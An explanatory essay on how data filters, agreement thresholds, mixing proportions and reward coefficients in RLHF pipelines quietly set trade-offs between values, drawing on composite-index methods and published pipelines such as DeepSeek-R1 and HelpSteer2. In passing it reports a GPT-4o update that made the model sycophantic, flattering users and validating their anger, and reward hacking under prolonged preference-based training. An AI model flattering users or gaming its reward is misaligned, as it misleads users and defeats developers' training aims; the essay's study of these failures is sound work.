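# Hidden value weightings in reward pipelines: how filters, thresholds and hyperparameters set trade-offs, and how to audit them

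## Reward pipelines, composite indices and three meanings of "weight"

In a reward pipeline, developers of an AI model collect judgements of its outputs, turn those judgements into scores, and train the model to produce outputs that score well. The scores usually combine several values. A developer may want answers that are correct, useful, safe and short, but an answer that gains on one of these often loses on another, so the pipeline has to include a rate for how much of one value to give up for another. Developers set part of that rate openly, by writing numbers into a formula. They set much of the rest through steps that look purely technical, such as discarding some data, picking a cut-off or choosing a unit.

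Statisticians know the problem from composite indices, which combine several indicators of how a country is doing into a single number, like the Human Development Index. Index builders have argued for decades about how to weight the indicators, and have methods for exposing and testing the weights.

### From judgements to a trained model

The best-known pipeline is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the standard recipe, which is to train a language model to follow instructions, train a reward model on collected preferences, and then optimize the language model against that reward model.

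Developers start with a set of prompts, and a model writes two or more responses to each. Annotators, who may be people or other models, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The two responses and the label make up a preference pair. Developers then filter out pairs they consider noisy or uninformative and fit a reward model to the rest. The reward model can score any response, including ones no annotator saw. Developers often add other reward components, such as an automatic check that a mathematical answer is right. Finally, they train the policy, the model that users will talk to, to write responses with a high combined score.

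The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually full settings for one such pipeline in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a reasoning model. It used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge each pair of responses for helpfulness four times, with the order of the two responses randomized, and averaged the four judgements. It kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1 and made sure that chosen and rejected responses had comparable lengths across the dataset, which left 66,000 pairs. It trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses individually labelled "safe" or "unsafe". For reasoning tasks, it used fixed rules instead of a reward model, with one reward for a correct answer and another for the required format.

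The policy training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the policy wrote 16 responses, and the algorithm converted each reward r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is the KL divergence (a statistical distance) multiplied by the KL coefficient. DeepSeek set the coefficient at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

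### What fitting a reward model does

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a score and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If both responses have equal scores, the chance that an annotator picks A is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is 88%. Developers fit the model by adjusting a neural network's parameters to make the collected labels as probable as possible. In practice, they minimize −log logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all pairs. Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

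The size of a difference in reward depends on how often annotators agree. If they prefer A to B in 75 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference is ln(75/25), about 1.1, whether their preferences are strong or weak. This matters when annotators want different things. Suppose 60 of 100 slightly prefer a short answer, while 40 strongly prefer a longer one with a safety warning. The short answer scores higher by ln(60/40), about 0.4. The make-up of the annotator pool has set a weight for caution that nobody wrote down.

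*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves the general result behind the example. Bradley-Terry fitting aggregates over "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the data, by the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that ranks an option by how well it does on average against the alternatives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) applies the result to annotators who disagree, where fitting a reward model also acts as a vote among them. With unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, one response outscores another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

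Some preferences do not fit the model because no single score can reproduce them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A because a different attribute dominates each comparison. It also cites a proof that pairwise labels from a mixed group cannot identify the group's distribution of preferences, which requires rankings of three or more responses. An auditor who receives only the finished pairs therefore cannot work out which people held which preferences.

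### Building a composite index

The standard manual on composite indices is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which sets out ten steps, from theoretical framework to presentation. Three of them produce the index value: choosing the indicators, normalizing them, and weighting and aggregating them (a single step in the manual).

The manual's running example is the Technology Achievement Index of the United Nations, which has eight indicators in four groups. Patents per head and years of schooling come in different units, so a builder first has to normalize them. A common method is min-max scaling:

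normalized value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

This puts every indicator between 0 and 1. The builder then multiplies each indicator by its weight and adds up the results. But the builder makes value judgements well before applying the weights. For example, the technology index takes logarithms of the telephone and electricity figures, so that further gains count for less in countries that already have plenty of both.

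Leaving the weights equal does not avoid the judgement either. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements" whichever method produces them, and notes that equal weighting can disguise the lack of any empirical basis. Equal weighting can also give topics unequal weight. An index with three health indicators and one education indicator, all weighted equally, gives health three quarters of the total. *Tools for Composite Indicators Building* (Nardo, Saisana and colleagues, 2005), a forerunner of the manual, counts the weights, the selection of indicators, the treatment of missing values and the aggregation model among the subjective choices, and warns that people can use such choices to manipulate the result.

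### Where the likeness holds and where it stops

Responses in a reward pipeline correspond to countries in a composite index, and reward components correspond to indicators. Both systems combine many values into one number, which is then used to make choices. A lender may use an index to decide which countries are eligible for loans, and a training algorithm uses the reward to determine which responses to make more likely.

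Rewards differ from composite indices because training on a reward changes what it scores, whereas the countries in an index are the same the day after it is published. Each update makes high-scoring responses more common, so the next update works on a different set of responses, and an influence measured at the start of training may be wrong by the end. DeepSeek encountered a version of this problem when it found that longer training on preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to raise the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. It therefore used those rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement learning stage.

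Composite indices can also influence what they measure, to some extent. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) mention in *Ratings and rankings* that a policy maker might merge universities just because a popular league table favours large ones. But a merger takes years and people can refuse it, whereas a training run applies its reward thousands of times without anyone deciding each case. A smaller difference is that readers of an index mostly care about rank, while GRPO also uses the distance between scores, so a distortion that preserves the order can still change what the policy learns.

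### Three meanings of "weight"

Take a reward with two components, accuracy and brevity, each marked from 0 to 10:

total = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.5 × brevity

A policy writes four responses to one prompt.

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 5.0 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| D | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |

The stated weight is the number in the formula, here 0.5 for both components.

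The exchange rate is how much of one value makes up for losing a unit of the other. In a weighted sum, it is the ratio of the two stated weights, so with equal weights one point of brevity makes up for one point of accuracy. Under other rules, it can vary with the marks. If the total were the geometric mean of the two marks, about a quarter of a point of brevity would make up for a whole point of accuracy at response A, which has high accuracy and low brevity.

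A component's effective weight is its influence on the totals that actually occur. Accuracy hardly varies among these four responses and brevity varies a lot, so brevity accounts for 97% of the variance in the total and accuracy for 3%. (Each share is the covariance between the weighted component and the total, divided by the variance of the total.) A policy trained on this group would learn mainly to be brief. If the responses to another prompt were all about equally short but some were badly wrong, the same formula would train the policy mainly to be accurate. The effective weight therefore depends on the data as well as the formula.

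A stated weight can be interpreted only if one knows the unit it multiplies. Suppose the developer now records accuracy as a percentage, so that 8 becomes 80. If they also cut its stated weight from 0.5 to 0.05, every total stays the same, and the smaller weight reflects no change in anyone's values. If they forget to adjust the weight, the formula still shows 0.5 and 0.5, but one point of brevity now offsets only one percentage point of accuracy instead of ten. Response B overtakes C, and accuracy's share of the variance rises from 3% to 74%.

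Weights in a weighted sum express trade-offs, as the OECD points out, but the people who choose them tend to think of them as measures of importance. Paruolo and colleagues examined six well-known indices and found that the stated weights rarely matched the measured importance of the variables. Unlike these indices, a reward model fitted to preference pairs has no stated weights for accuracy or brevity. Its scores still imply a rate of trade-off between them, which an outsider can find only by testing.

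### What makes a weighting hidden

A developer may know its weights and keep them private. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the reward signals "and their relative weighting" shape how a model behaves. It lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the considerations, but does not give their weights.

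A weighting can also be published without explanation. DeepSeek combined its accuracy and format rewards "with the same weight" and gave no reason for the choice. If both rewards run from 0 to 1, a wrong answer in the right format scores the same as a correct answer in the wrong format, and it isn't obvious why anyone would want that. DeepSeek did give a reason for a third reward, which encourages the model to keep its reasoning in one language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this reward slightly reduces performance and justifies the loss by readability, so readers can judge the trade-off for themselves.

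The hardest case is a weighting that its developers do not know. The withdrawn GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone chose to do this, and adding another signal to the sum can by itself reduce the primary signal's effective weight.

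In 2026, OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, the company compared training outputs with and without words like "goblin" and "gremlin" and found that one signal scored outputs with those words higher than otherwise similar answers. The habit was most common under a "Nerdy" personality setting but spread beyond it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, but that GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause.

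Leaving a value out gives it a stated weight of zero, which is easy to miss because the value doesn't appear in the formula. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for medical explanations that adds up terms for length, variety of vocabulary and punctuation, with a penalty for very short outputs. The reward has no term for medical correctness or safety. The paper discloses this gap and relies on earlier supervised training to keep the answers factual.

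### Where the choices enter

Each stage of the pipeline offers its own way to shift the balance between values, and most of them never touch a stated weight.

| Stage | Technical choice | What it can shift |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | Share of prompts on which a given value is at stake | Effective weight of that value |
| Annotation | Who judges, and under what instructions | Exchange rates the reward model learns |
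| Filtering | Which preference pairs to discard | Exchange rates the reward model learns |
| Combining rewards | Coefficients | Stated weights and exchange rates |
| Combining rewards | Units and scaling | Exchange rates, with stated weights unchanged |
| Combining rewards | Cut-offs | Whether one value can make up for another at all |
| Policy training | Normalization within groups | Effective weights |
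| Policy training | KL coefficient | Exchange rate between reward and staying close to the reference model |
| Generation, in some image models | Guidance scale, which sets how strongly the output follows the prompt | Exchange rate between matching the prompt and variety |

These choices also interact, so checking them one at a time is risky. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments independently before merging them into a single model. Each of the main changes in the sycophantic update had looked beneficial on its own.

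## How filtering and mixing preference data changes what a reward model values

A reward model learns its exchange rates from preference pairs, so they depend on which pairs and whose labels it is trained on. In the earlier example, where 60 annotators prefer a short answer and 40 prefer a longer one with a safety warning, the short answer's reward is about 0.4 higher. If the developer drops half of the 40 as unreliable, the gap grows to ln(60/20), or about 1.1, and the reward model gives caution less weight even though no annotator's preference has changed.

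Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, left out nearly half of UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preference pairs judged by a language model. They trained on 33,000 of its nearly 64,000 pairs and put the details of the selection in an appendix.

### What HelpSteer2 kept

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the filters used on NVIDIA's dataset of the same name, which was built to train reward models. NVIDIA's vendor, Scale AI, engaged about 1,000 US-based annotators. At least three of them rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points.

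| Filter | What NVIDIA or its vendor dropped | Whose judgement or which value loses |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Non-English prompts | People who use a model in other languages |
| Topic | Prompts containing code | Qualities that matter mainly in code |
| Annotators | Ratings from annotators whom the vendor deemed "untrusted" or who consistently had low agreement with others | Steady dissenters, along with careless workers |
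| Ratings | All but the three ratings most in agreement | The one or two outliers on a contested response |
| Pairs | Both responses, if the remaining helpfulness ratings for either differed by more than 2 points (about 10% of samples) | Both sides of the sharpest disagreements |

In total, the filters removed about half of all annotations and left 10,681 prompts with two responses each.

The first two exclusions were practical, because the annotators were not expected to know other languages and had no coding expertise. Wang and colleagues write that they chose the 2-point threshold to "balance the proportion of retained data and the relative noise". They add that annotators can also differ because of subjectivity or individual preference. So they knew the cut would remove some real preferences, but they don't mention whose when they explain the threshold.

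NVIDIA kept the rule in its next dataset of this kind, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). It dropped samples on which even the three closest annotators differed by more than 2 points, because the task may have been "overly subjective" or the annotators may have missed something. For the remaining samples, it averaged the three preferences and rounded the result. Mild preferences in opposite directions can cancel out to a tie, and NVIDIA left ties out of reward model training, so some of the mild disagreement was removed too.

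Filters like these improve the usual measure of data quality, which is agreement between annotators. In HelpSteer2, agreement on helpfulness, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during collection and to 0.791 after the final cut. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that high agreement scores require removing divergent annotators or labels, so that teams mistake a manufactured consensus for quality. That claim is too strong for HelpSteer2, because NVIDIA also clarified its guidelines during collection, which should produce real agreement. But the rise to 0.706 reflects both the clearer guidelines and the removals, and the rise to 0.791 follows almost automatically from dropping the samples with the widest disagreement.

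### What annotators disagree about

Whether such filters remove noise or preferences depends on why annotators disagree. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues, some of whom had also built HelpSteer2, examined that dataset's individual ratings, including those for samples left out of the public release. They also examined the individual ratings in MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each.

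A pair counted as contested if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator either called it a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

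The team then read samples of the contested pairs and sorted them by cause. The commonest causes were these:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
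| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Errors are the cause closest to noise, because annotators may miss them or differ on how serious they are. They appear in a minority of contested pairs, and length appears about two to three times as often. The percentages are rough, since three of the researchers tested the categories on 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately.

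Real disagreement about length can also disappear from the finished data. In HelpSteer2, verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, which Wang and colleagues welcome because a reward model can then learn that long answers aren't better. But the correlation would also be near zero if some people wanted long answers and others wanted short ones, and the causes of disagreement in the contested pairs suggest that many did. A reward model that learns from the averages would treat length as unimportant even for people who strongly prefer long or short answers.

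The zeros for safety in HelpSteer2 probably come from its prompts and instructions. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset of harmful requests, whereas HelpSteer2's annotators had instructions to flag unsafe content. HelpSteer2 therefore offers little evidence of how people weigh safety against helpfulness. A reward model that NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer2 still picked the right response in 92.8% of the safety tasks on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, so some of its preference for safe responses may come from its base model.

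Zhang and colleagues also tested how a reward model trained to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings scores contested pairs. When annotators agreed on the better response, the model's scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points. When annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the average difference was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement than to the 0.86 for pairs that most annotators called a tie.

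Training on every individual label did not fix this. The researchers used the size of the reward gap to predict which pairs were contested, and the predictions were slightly worse than chance whether the model had learned from aggregated or individual labels. A single score cannot distinguish a response that most people find average from one that half love and half hate. Reward models that predicted a mean and a spread for each response did modestly better at identifying contested pairs, scoring 0.58 on HelpSteer2 and 0.62 on MultiPref, where 0.5 is chance. They predicted the preferred response about as accurately as the ordinary models. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly argues that methods that collect diverse judgements can still lose that diversity if they end by selecting one target.

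### What agreement rules do to a 70/30 split

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer blunt responses and 30% prefer responses that aren't blunt. If the developer keeps every label, the best-fitting reward difference between the two is ln(70/30), about 0.85.

Suppose the developer asks three random annotators about each pair and keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. All three choose the blunt response with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and all three reject it with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. The developer keeps 37% of the pairs, and these split 93 to 7 in favor of the blunt response. The reward difference grows to ln(0.343/0.027), about 2.54, which is three times the original because cubing the odds triples their logarithm.

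Seeing the effect on the balance between values requires comparing two traits. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer responses that don't insult the user and 5% prefer ones that do.

| Rule | 70/30 becomes | Reward difference | 95/5 becomes | Reward difference | Ratio of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every label | 70/30 | 0.85 | 95/5 | 2.94 | 3.5 |
| Majority of three | 78/22 | 1.29 | 99.3/0.7 | 4.92 | 3.8 |
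| Majority of five | 84/16 | 1.64 | 99.9/0.1 | 6.76 | 4.1 |
| Only unanimous threes | 93/7 | 2.54 | 99.99/0.01 | 8.83 | 3.5 |

Majority voting raises the ratio, so it shifts weight from the contested trait to the uncontested one. Taking the majority of five annotators comes closest to HelpSteer2's rule, which keeps the three annotations that agree most. When there are only two options, at least three of the five annotators always agree, so this rule selects the majority's choice and makes it look unanimous.

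The unanimity rule leaves the ratio at 3.5, because it triples both differences. But it keeps 86% of the pairs about insults and only 37% of those about tone. If the dataset started with equal numbers of each, the share about tone falls from 50% to 30%, and a reward model that can't fit everything will fit tone less well. The tripling also matters if the developer adds the score to another reward component, because everything the reward model learned then counts three times as much relative to that component, even though the stated weights stay the same.

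These figures hold when annotators are drawn at random for each pair. If the same three people judge every pair, the result depends on who they are.

### Tests of majority voting

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of handling disagreement in real ratings. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated responses to prompts about gender, and people who rated the same response differed in 85.3% of cases. The researchers then trained seven language models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Another language model scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses.

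| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Requiring full agreement may have done poorly largely because it left too little data. Raters disagreed on 85% of the 1,761 responses, which leaves only about 260. Averaging the ratings and using only the first rater's both keep every response, so they can be compared more fairly, and averaging reduced toxicity by over 50% more than using the first rater did. Majority voting did barely better than using one rater. A rater who finds a response very toxic shifts the average towards that view but has no effect on a majority vote that goes the other way.

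The choice of annotators also mattered. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings were less toxic by 0.035 than models trained on men's. The choice between averaging and majority voting, which looks like a minor technical step, made about twice as much difference (0.071). Ali and colleagues did remove about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, rushing or giving suspiciously uniform answers. Attention checks are a safer filter than removing people for low agreement, because they don't depend on whether a rater agrees with the others.

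Similar losses appear in safety labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports samples that particular demographic groups consider harmful but that a model trained on majority labels would not learn to treat as harmful. It proposes adding the rules that fit under-represented groups to those that fit the majority. In its design, a rule can only make a sample count as more unsafe, so adding rules can raise the weight of caution but never lower it, which doesn't help a group that finds the majority too cautious.

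It is uncertain how much of this applies to reward models. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts in one dataset and found that models trained on majority labels are overconfident where annotators disagree. The paper presents the extension to reward models as a hypothesis and acknowledges that a 2–1 vote might just mean one annotator misread the post. With three annotators, a developer often can't tell a misreading from a minority view.

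### Minimum gaps between the two responses

As described earlier, DeepSeek kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. The argument for such a rule is that small gaps are often noise. Meta tested the helpfulness reward model for its Llama 2 chat models on new helpfulness comparisons. The model agreed with annotators 80.7% of the time when they had called one response significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time, little better than chance, when they had called it negligibly better or were unsure.

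A minimum score gap removes the most evidence about values that carry a low weight in the score. Suppose a judge scores responses as correctness + 0.2 × tone, with both marked from 0 to 10. Two equally correct responses must then differ by more than 5 points in tone to pass DeepSeek's threshold. The filter removes nearly every pair that differs only in tone, so most of the tone differences left in the reward model's training data come with differences in correctness.

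Researchers disagree on whether to select preference pairs with large or small gaps between the chosen and rejected responses. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trained models on sets of 5,000 pairs and found that larger gaps gave better results on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of chat answers. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead selects pairs with the smallest gaps, measured by a DPO model's implicit rewards rather than a separate score. The reason given is that, under the DPO loss function, the model learns little from pairs it already separates well. If the chosen response leads by d, the strength of the training signal is 1 − logistic(d), which is 0.5 at d = 0, 0.27 at d = 1 and 0.05 at d = 3.

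Both rules are meant to improve performance, and neither accounts for which value is at stake in the pairs it drops. That could matter, because *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* also cites earlier work in which dropping difficult pairs hurt performance on tasks about trustworthiness. So a filter can raise a chat score while lowering performance on other tasks. The paper argues for keeping the difficult pairs and training on them differently.

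The best evidence that the choice of filter matters little comes from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), whose method scores each response against a list of yes-or-no requirements written for that instruction. The researchers compared two filters, one that kept the pairs with the largest gap in overall score and one that kept those with the largest gap on any single requirement. The choice made almost no difference when they discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs, and performance fell sharply under both filters when they discarded 90%. This offers some reassurance to developers who use moderate filters, but both benchmarks in the comparison measure instruction following, so a shift between caution and helpfulness could have gone unnoticed.

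### Dropping the pairs in which values conflict

Some pairs matter more than others for the exchange rate. Let the reward be a × accuracy + c × caution, and consider two pairs:

- One response is more accurate by 4 points and less cautious by 3, and annotators prefer it. Then 4a > 3c, so a/c is above 0.75.
- One response is more accurate by 2 points and less cautious by 3, and annotators reject it. Then 2a < 3c, so a/c is below 1.5.

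Together, the two labels show that a point of accuracy is worth between 0.75 and 1.5 points of caution. If the developer then drops every pair in which accuracy and caution conflict, perhaps because annotators find such pairs confusing, the preferred response in each remaining pair is better on at least one value and worse on neither. Any positive a and c give that response the higher score, so the remaining labels fit weights of 100 to 1 as well as 1 to 100.

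The trained reward model will still have an exchange rate, but that rate will come from the model's starting point, the training settings and the mix of gaps in the remaining pairs. (Annotators' mistakes would give a little information about their real exchange rate, since people err more often when two responses are close.) A reviewer who checks whether the reward model reproduces the labels will find nothing wrong.

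Other filters can partially do this unintentionally. If a and c both equal 1, the responses in each of the two pairs above differ by exactly 1 point in total, so a rule like DeepSeek's would drop both pairs. In general, the pairs that determine an exchange rate most precisely are the hardest for people to decide. They have small gaps, and annotators are likely to disagree about them, so agreement filters tend to remove them too.

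Meta left out of Llama 2's safety preference data every comparison in which annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed that people would also find safer responses better. The data therefore contain no pair in which helpfulness outweighs a difference between safe and unsafe. As a result, the labels can increase the weight the reward model gives to safety, but they set no upper limit on it. A developer may well want that, but the data-cleaning rule is also a decision about values.

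It makes sense to drop conflicts when one of the signals is unreliable. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, applied such a filter during policy training on mathematics problems, where one signal checks the final answer and another scores the reasoning steps. Claude, acting as judge, found flawed reasoning in 26% of a model's correct answers. Rewarding those answers would teach the model to reason badly. If the two signals are simply added together, the policy can exploit errors in the reasoning scores. The filter ranks correct and incorrect answers separately and keeps those on which the signals agree best, which removed 66% of the correct answers with flawed reasoning. With equal compute, the trained models gained almost 2% over the alternatives.

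The filter also reduces what the policy can learn about how to rank a lucky correct answer against a well-reasoned wrong one. This does little harm in mathematics, because a model can aim for both sound reasoning and a correct answer. But helpfulness and caution often conflict, and a developer most needs to know what people want in the cases where they do.

### Topics, languages and mixing proportions

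Excluding a topic from preference data also excludes the values at stake in it. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* starts from real chatbot conversations and leaves out any that are toxic, non-English or longer than two turns. Toxic conversations are where a model most often has to choose between complying and refusing.

Developers also set the mix of the data that remains after filtering. NVIDIA grouped the HelpSteer2 prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from each, so a rare topic counts as much as a popular one. It also gave the most complex prompts twice the weight of those at other complexity levels, which favours whatever people value in answers to complicated requests.

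The proportions in which preference data sources are mixed matter most when the sources imply different trade-offs between values. Suppose a developer pools labels from two groups of annotators who compare a helpful but risky answer with a cautious one. Annotators with safety instructions choose the cautious answer 90% of the time, and those with helpfulness instructions choose it 30% of the time.

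| Share of safety labels | Cautious answer wins | Its lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | +1.66 |
| 50% | 60% | +0.41 |
| 10% | 36% | −0.58 |

The preference flips when safety labels make up a third of the mix. No annotator and no instruction changes between the rows.

Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2. The safety model's training mix was 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data, because Meta found that the 10% especially improved accuracy when both responses were safe. The helpfulness model was trained on Meta's helpfulness data and an equal amount of safety and public data. Meta chose both mixes by experiment. The resulting models value different things. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, the safety model agreed with the annotators 56.2% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%. A developer who keeps two models still has to decide how to trade safety against helpfulness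 when combining their scores, which Meta did with a safety cut-off.

The worked example overstates the effect because Meta's safety annotators concentrated on adversarial prompts, which a reward model can learn to recognize and score using a different trade-off. The mixing proportions matter most for prompts that could have come from either source, such as a question about medication doses.

### Reweighting instead of dropping

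A developer can also keep a pair and change how much it counts. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, used this to fit reward models to people in seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. They started from a general-purpose reward model and discarded the pairs on which it already agreed with a country's raters, which left a third to a half of the data. They then gave each remaining pair the weight

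weight = min(1, e^((r_chosen − r_rejected)/β))

where r is the general model's reward and β is a setting that the developer chooses. If the general model prefers the response that the raters rejected by 1 point, and β is 1, the pair counts for 0.37. If it prefers that response by 3 points, the pair counts for 0.05.

The table shows how often one reward model agreed with the raters, averaged over the seven countries. The right-hand column covers only test pairs that reflect a country's distinctive preferences.

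| Training data | All test pairs | Distinctive pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filtered pairs, equal weights | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Filtered pairs, reduced weights | 62.7% | 40.6% |

All three rows use the same people and the same judgements, but agreement on the distinctive pairs ranges from 27% to 63%. Filtering alone produces a model that contradicts the mainstream so often that it does worse than chance overall, and reducing the weights corrects this.

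Oh and colleagues give less weight to preference pairs that strongly disagree with the general model, both to avoid an excessively skewed model and because such pairs are more likely to be errors. They acknowledge that a pair can be distinctive without being wrong. The pairs with the least weight may include those where a country's values differ most from the general model's. β sets how much to reduce their weight, so it acts as a weight on cultural difference even though it looks like an ordinary training parameter.

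OpenAI had run into the side effects of filtering earlier, in training data for image generation. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains how the company removed violent and sexual images before training. OpenAI set the filter's threshold to catch nearly all the bad images, even though this meant losing many harmless ones, because it reasoned that it could teach a model new things later but would struggle to make it forget. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule.

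The filter also removed images of women more often than images of men. In the captions, the word "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6%. For the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on unfiltered data already produced more men than women, and one trained on filtered data produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualized contexts more often and that the filter might be biased. Nobody had intended to change the share of women, and the filter used only the images, not their captions.

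OpenAI corrected the shift by reweighting. It trained a classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and weighted each remaining image by

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

Reweighting therefore gave more weight to the kinds of images that the filter had made scarce, and it brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" to within about 1% of their original values. But reweighting can only boost examples that survive the filter, and this limit also applies to preference data. If a filter removes every pair in which accuracy and caution conflict, reweighting can't bring those pairs back.

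The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. OpenAI's stated reasons were to enlarge the training set and reduce the model's bias against generating images of women.

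## Why the stated weight of a reward differs from its effect

In the earlier example of four responses, accuracy and brevity had equal stated weights, but brevity dominated the total because accuracy hardly varied. Statisticians worked out the general rule for composite indices, and reinforcement learning researchers later arrived at the same formula.

### Deriving the influence of one component

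Write the total as y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_kx_k, where each w is a stated weight and each x is a component. The covariance of one component with the total is the sum of its covariances with all the weighted components, including itself:

Cov(x_i, y) = Σ_j w_j Cov(x_i, x_j)

The variance of the total adds up these covariances, each multiplied by its own weight:

Var(y) = Σ_i w_i Cov(x_i, y)

The squared correlation between a component and the total is therefore

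R_i² = [Σ_j w_j Cov(x_i, x_j)]² / [Var(x_i) × Var(y)]

If the components are uncorrelated, this reduces to

R_i² = w_i² Var(x_i) / Σ_j w_j² Var(x_j)

A component's stated weight and standard deviation affect its influence only through their product, so doubling either has the same effect. Because this product is squared, a component's share of influence can differ from its stated weight even when all standard deviations are equal. For example, stated weights of 2/3 and 1/3 then give shares of 80% and 20%.

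Paruolo and colleagues use a more general measure, which they call the main effect. The statistician Karl Pearson introduced it in 1905 as the correlation ratio:

S_i = Var(E[y | x_i]) / Var(y)

The main effect of x_i is the share of the variance in the totals that would disappear, on average, if one could hold x_i fixed. To estimate it, one can group responses with similar values of x_i, average the totals in each group, and divide the variance of these averages by the variance of all totals. The main effect equals R_i² when the averages, plotted against x_i, lie on a straight line.

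A feature's correlation with the reward can be very different from its main effect. Suppose a reward depends only on length, peaks at 300 words and falls equally on both sides. If lengths are spread symmetrically around 300, length has zero correlation with the reward but a main effect of 1. An auditor who only checked correlations would wrongly conclude that length didn't matter.

The effective weight defined earlier, w_i Cov(x_i, y) / Var(y), is a third measure. Effective weights always add up to 1, but they can be negative, which is why Paruolo and colleagues prefer the main effect. For a weighted sum of independent components, all three measures agree.

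### A dean with three criteria

Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, and gives each criterion a weight of 1/3. Suppose the criteria are uncorrelated and have variances of 7, 1 and 1. The variance of the total is (7 + 1 + 1)/9 = 1, and the criteria contribute 7/9, 1/9 and 1/9 of it, so publications count seven times as much as teaching.

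(Paruolo and colleagues print 1/63 for the last two, in the journal version as well. That is the result of dividing by the variance of publications instead of that of teaching. The shares of uncorrelated criteria must add up to 1, and with 1/63 they would add up to 0.81.)

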